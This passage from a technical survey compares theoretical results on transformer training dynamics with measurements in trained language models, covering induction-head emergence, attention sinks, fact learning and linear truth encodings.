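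In the first stage, every step raises the lead of each correct logit by exactly the step size, so after steps that add up to $\Delta$, the loss for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens is $\ln(1 + (K-1)e^{-\Delta})$. This is also the lowest loss that the second stage can reach. In the second stage, the excess over this value after $t$ steps is at most

$$C_1\, t^{C_2}\, e^{-C_3 \sqrt t},$$

for constants that depend on the data and on the training settings. The steps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, and the first must be below an unspecified bound. Each context must contain a token that predicts the right answer, at least as often as any other token, and a single $W$ must be able to rank these tokens first in all contexts.

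For Muon, the margin is the smallest lead in attention score divided by the largest singular value of $W$. For gradient descent on a merged matrix, it is the smallest lead divided by $\|W\|_F$, which depends on all the singular values. For example, suppose two orthogonal queries of length 1 have separate sets of tokens, with one competing token for the first query and three for the second. To give the correct token a lead of 1, $W$ must map the first query to a vector of length at least 0.71 and the second to one of length at least 0.87. Minimising $\|W\|_F$ gives exactly these lengths. Minimising the largest singular value allows any length from 0.71 to 0.87 for the first query, because the largest singular value here depends only on the longer vector.

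Wu and colleagues show that the margin reaches its maximum with an error of order $(\ln t)/\sqrt t$. If Adam replaces Muon in both stages, attention converges to the solution with the smallest $\|W\|_F$, as in the max-margin results for gradient descent, with an error that can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$. Their proof keeps Adam's $\epsilon$ fixed, and late in training the gradients are far smaller than $\epsilon$, so Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. Adam behaves like sign descent when the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$. A result about sign descent may therefore describe Adam early in training but not in the long run.

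In experiments with 64 tokens and 1,024 contexts, Muon came closer than Adam to maximising its own margin after 20,000 steps, while Adam came closer to maximising the other margin. The learned rankings also carry over to new contexts. If training with a given query has ranked token $a$ above $b$ in one context and $b$ above $c$ in another, the model ranks $a$ above $c$ when $a$ and $c$ first appear together with that query.

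## Whether the predictions hold in trained language models

Most experiments train a small transformer on the same artificial data that the theorem describes. Such an experiment can show whether one of the theorem's simplifications matters, but it keeps the other assumptions. A stricter test checks a prediction of the theory in a model trained on natural text. The prediction could concern the order in which abilities appear, the effect of frequency or context length on learning time, or the form of a weight matrix. Im and colleagues come close to this when they compare the early weights of Pythia-1.4B with corpus statistics. Musat and colleagues identify circuits from trained weights, but their models were trained on synthetic lists.

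Tests of learning order also need checkpoints from very early in training, which few public models have. The first checkpoint of the open OLMo models comes after about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads form. Many of the tests use Pythia because it has earlier checkpoints.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues (2022) prompted interest in this question with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They reported that induction heads appear abruptly and early in the training of language models with at least two layers, whatever their size, and argued that these heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning. The theorems on induction heads came later and tried to explain what they had observed. Lavie and colleagues call their own phase transition only "reminiscent" of the one in large models.

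Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. To detect an induction head, they fed the model a random sequence of tokens twice. At each token of the second copy, they measured how much attention a head gave to the token that came next in the first copy. This score stayed low at first, then rose sharply, and they took the start of the rise as the moment of emergence.

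For $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of weight updates before emergence is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}} .$$

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Updates before emergence | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

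The formula is a regression on 35 models and doesn't follow from any theorem. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula fits, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance. All the GPT-2 runs used the same peak learning rate, and tuning it for each batch size might change the exponents.

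Quadrupling the context length here more than halves the number of updates needed to form an induction head, whereas in the theorems of Muşat and colleagues and of Wang, E and colleagues, longer contexts delay the head. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context gives each update more tokens to learn from, contains more repeated pairs, and makes the right token harder to find. The theorems isolate the third effect, since they use exact gradients and usually keep the number of repetitions fixed. In natural text, the first two effects seem to outweigh it. The measurement therefore doesn't refute the theorems, but using them to predict the effect of context length in pretraining would give the wrong direction.

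The theorems don't cover the effect of batch size, because they assume exact gradients, which involve no batch. But increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 sequences cuts the number of updates by more than half, so gradient noise probably affects the timing a good deal.

Model size made no measurable difference. This fits the timing theorem of Muşat and colleagues better than the sparse-attention formula of Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, because embedding dimension plays no role in the theorem, while a larger one lengthens the plateau in the formula. But larger models also differ in depth and number of heads, and neither theory covers those changes.

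### Repetition in natural text

Several theorems predict that models learn recall earlier when the training text has more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues tested this by selecting web text with more or fewer chunks that contain a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the attention score rise more steeply once it began to rise. The heads also tended to form earlier, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). The experiment varied how many chunks contained any repetition, whereas the formulas use how often the relevant pair recurs within one context.

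In a second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text generated from natural bigram statistics, in contexts of 64 tokens. They varied how often a token reappears in the context (frequency) and how often it is then followed by the same token as before (reliability). Induction heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when the frequency was 0.9. They did form at a reliability of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.1, even though the number of repeated pairs is the same. Bietti and colleagues, like Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, assume that a trigger always has the same successor within a sequence, which fixes the reliability at 1, so their theorems cannot predict a threshold of this kind.

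The choice of measure also affects when emergence appears to occur. A model that moves the correct token from last to second place in its ranking has learned a lot, but its accuracy has not changed. Accordingly, in a run by Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy on repeated sequences rose a little later than the attention score and the average rank.

Induction heads may also explain less of in-context learning than Olsson and colleagues thought. As Aoyama and colleagues note, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find that models learn a task from a few examples by relying on function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples have in common. A theorem could therefore correctly describe how induction heads form without explaining how a language model learns from examples. This problem adds to the objection by Shen and colleagues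 that pretraining text looks nothing like a list of regression problems.

### Exact and partial matches

The theorems on induction heads with several parents describe a head that looks for exact matches of the relevant history. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, argue that trained heads are softer than this. Suppose that the next token depends on the previous $k$ tokens. If $n_s$ of the $k$ tokens before position $s$ agree with the latest $k$ tokens, a two-layer transformer can give position $s$ a weight of $e^{\beta n_s}$ and predict

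$$\hat p(m) = \frac{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}\, \mathbf 1[x_s = m]}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}} .$$

With $k = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, full, half and failed matches have weights of 54.6, 7.4 and 1. If the context contains one full match followed by $c$, four half matches followed by $d$ and ten failures followed by $e$, the model gives $c$ a probability of 58 per cent, $d$ 31 per cent and $e$ 11 per cent. A head that only counted exact matches would give $c$ a probability of 100 per cent after a single match. In tasks where one token is always the best, training increases the attention weights forever, but here infinite weights would make the predictions worse when matches are rare.

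This result concerns what a transformer can represent. The evidence that training finds the solution comes from a toy task with five symbols, where each token depends on the previous two. The trained models included a standard two-layer transformer with a feed-forward network, normalisation and learned embeddings. Its attention followed the predicted pattern. When shorter histories carried information about longer ones, it gave weight to places where only one of the two previous tokens matched, as well as to full matches. In that case, a hand-built model with two trainable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained ones. The trained models also gave more weight to a match on the latest token than on the one before it, which makes sense because histories with the same latest token had more structure in common. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models and natural text to future work,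 so their formula is still only a prediction for language models.

The same construction can also use the special token that marks the start of a sequence. If the model always gives this token a fixed amount of attention, and the token's embedding is an even mixture of the whole vocabulary, it adds a small constant to every count, so the prediction never rests entirely on one or two matches. The models trained with a start token learned to do this, although D'Angelo and colleagues had fixed the token's embedding at the even mixture beforehand.

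### Attention to the first token

In language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Most of the theorems exclude this pattern because their sequences have no token to serve as a sink and their single head is always needed for the task.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain attention sinks using a task in which an attention head is only sometimes useful. The data follow the Shakespeare character statistics of Bietti and colleagues, except that each of three trigger characters is followed by a copy of the character before it. A one-layer model learns to do the copying with its attention head and the rest with its feed-forward network. The head isn't needed at non-trigger characters, but its softmax weights must still add up to one. It therefore attends to the start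 token, whose value vector has become very small, so its output is close to zero. Guo and colleagues derive from the training dynamics that the two changes reinforce each other, because attention to the start token shrinks its value vector, and a smaller value vector makes the token a better place to put unneeded attention.

They then checked the theory in open language models, including training checkpoints of OLMo-7B.

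| Prediction about the start token | Theory | Small model | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead in attention score grows logarithmically | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its value vector keeps shrinking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its vector between layers grows linearly in length | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| All other tokens give it nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is a better test than most, because it follows several quantities through the training of a large model, including the one in the last row, which nobody had previously documented. Logarithmic growth would have been the most specific confirmation, because it is a prediction about speed, but the result on that point was inconclusive. The result in the third row seems to depend on the optimiser. In the small model, the start token's vector did not grow unusually long when training used plain stochastic gradient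 descent instead of Adam.

Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. Their explanation implies that attention sinks should disappear if attention weights no longer have to add up to one. The sinks did disappear in the small model when ReLU replaced softmax. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which replacing softmax with independent sigmoid functions prevented sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a matching curve, because changing the supposed cause eliminated the sinks.

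### How a model learns facts

Nichani and colleagues proved that a linear attention model learns relations before subjects, so it passes through a stage where it predicts the right kind of answer but can't pick out the correct one. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for this stage in an ordinary eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding weights. They trained it with AdamW on biographies of fictional people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and many different sentences can express each attribute. They tested the model on each person using wordings that were absent from that person's training biographies.

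The loss went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each answer is, then its loss plateaued at the lowest value possible without any information about individuals, and finally it learned the individual facts. This matches the predicted order, although the model is very different from the one in the proof.

The cause of the plateau is less certain. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so its plateau comes from small gradients. In practice, a model also has to see several biographies of the same person to learn that a birthplace belongs to that person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which Zucchet and colleagues regard as support for this second explanation. But attention clearly matters too, because the plateau disappeared when they trained a new model using the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it. Patterns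 from the first thousand steps were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because early attention shifts away from the name and toward the words that identify the attribute. The three phases also appeared when recurrent layers replaced attention, so the order of learning is not specific to transformers.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, as we would expect from the sparse-attention theory. The attention circuit formed sooner and then worked for everybody, but the model took longer to learn the rarest people. With frequencies proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, the plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At higher values of $\alpha$, the model probably overfitted to the most common people.

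The timing of hallucination fits the theory less well. Nichani and colleagues place hallucination in the intermediate stage, but during the plateau the biography model spread its probability over the possible answers and was not overconfident. It became confidently wrong about people it had never seen only when it began to learn facts about the people in its training data.

When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on new people only, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network without any attention lost accuracy in the same way. The forgetting therefore seems to occur in the feed-forward memories, where real models do not separate facts as fully as orthogonal embeddings would.

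The biographies consist of English sentences, but from templates. Zucchet and colleagues describe the extension to natural text as speculation.

### True and false statements

In many language models, a linear classifier can separate the representations of true statements from those of false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) derive this from a one-layer model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, then look for the same process in pretrained models.

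Their training sequences contain two subjects with their attributes, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. Either both attributes are correct or both are random. Whether the first statement is true therefore tells the model how far to trust its memory for the second. Attention is uniform and the embeddings are one-hot. Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$. With all coefficients set to 1 and the positional terms left out, training gives the value matrix $W$ the form

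$$W e_x = u_{g(x)} - e_x, \qquad W e_y = e_{g^{-1}(y)} - u_y .$$

If $y = g(x)$, the two expressions add up to zero. Otherwise, four vectors of length 1 remain. At the position of $y$, the average of the two expressions is added to the token's own embedding and its positional encoding, so the resulting vector has length $\sqrt 2$ after a true statement and $\sqrt 3$ after a false one. Normalisation divides by this length. The coordinate for the position, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear classifier can separate them. Without normalisation, no linear classifier can. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps produce the main blocks of this matrix in a simplified model without positional encodings.

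When all parameters were trained, small transformers learned the facts within 1,000 batches, and the separation of true from false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. The theory failed in one case, when every training sequence was true. It predicts the separation there too, but models with trainable attention learned to ignore the first statement, and the separation did not appear.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a test on natural text using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain it was after four false statements than after four true ones, and how well a linear classifier could tell the two contexts apart. A classifier score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

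| Training step | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, but it is weak. By step 10,000 the model had reached 63 per cent of its final score on facts and 55 per cent of its final extra uncertainty, so the two developed almost together. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The outcome resembles the prediction, but apparently arises through a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

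The results matched the behavioural prediction more closely. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true statements as after two false ones. When the statements were false, moving the model's internal vectors in the direction of "true" tended to raise that probability. The assumption that falsehoods cluster also has some support. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, these labels record whether an event is presented as having happened, which is only an indirect measure of false statements.

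### Parts of real models that remain open

Feed-forward layers store much of the factual knowledge in language models, but the convergence theorem of Nichani and colleagues covers a model without them. Zucchet and colleagues attribute forgetting to these layers but leave it to later work to explain in more detail how the layers change.

The proof about truth requires normalisation, but normalisation seems not to be the cause in Pythia. Ravfogel and colleagues name a systematic study of the alternatives as an open task. They also leave learned embeddings open, offering only a preliminary analysis. Along the main direction of variation in their trained models, the embedding of a subject was roughly the negative of the embedding of its attribute, which fixed orthogonal embeddings rule out. A true pair therefore cancelled before the value matrix was applied.

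Depth is hard to test because proofs rarely go beyond two or three layers. The GPT-2 models of Aoyama and colleagues had up to 24 layers, but the regression covers only when the heads appear, not how computation is divided among the layers. They trained models with up to 350 million weights and studied models with up to 7 billion, and they call for tests on larger ones.

Natural token frequencies matter at least in borderline cases. In a synthetic experiment by Aoyama and colleagues with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when token frequencies followed the steep distribution of natural language and the tokens also fell into categories. They did not form with uniform frequencies, which proofs usually assume. Tokenization could also change the result, because splitting words into pieces creates repeated pairs that whole words would not have.
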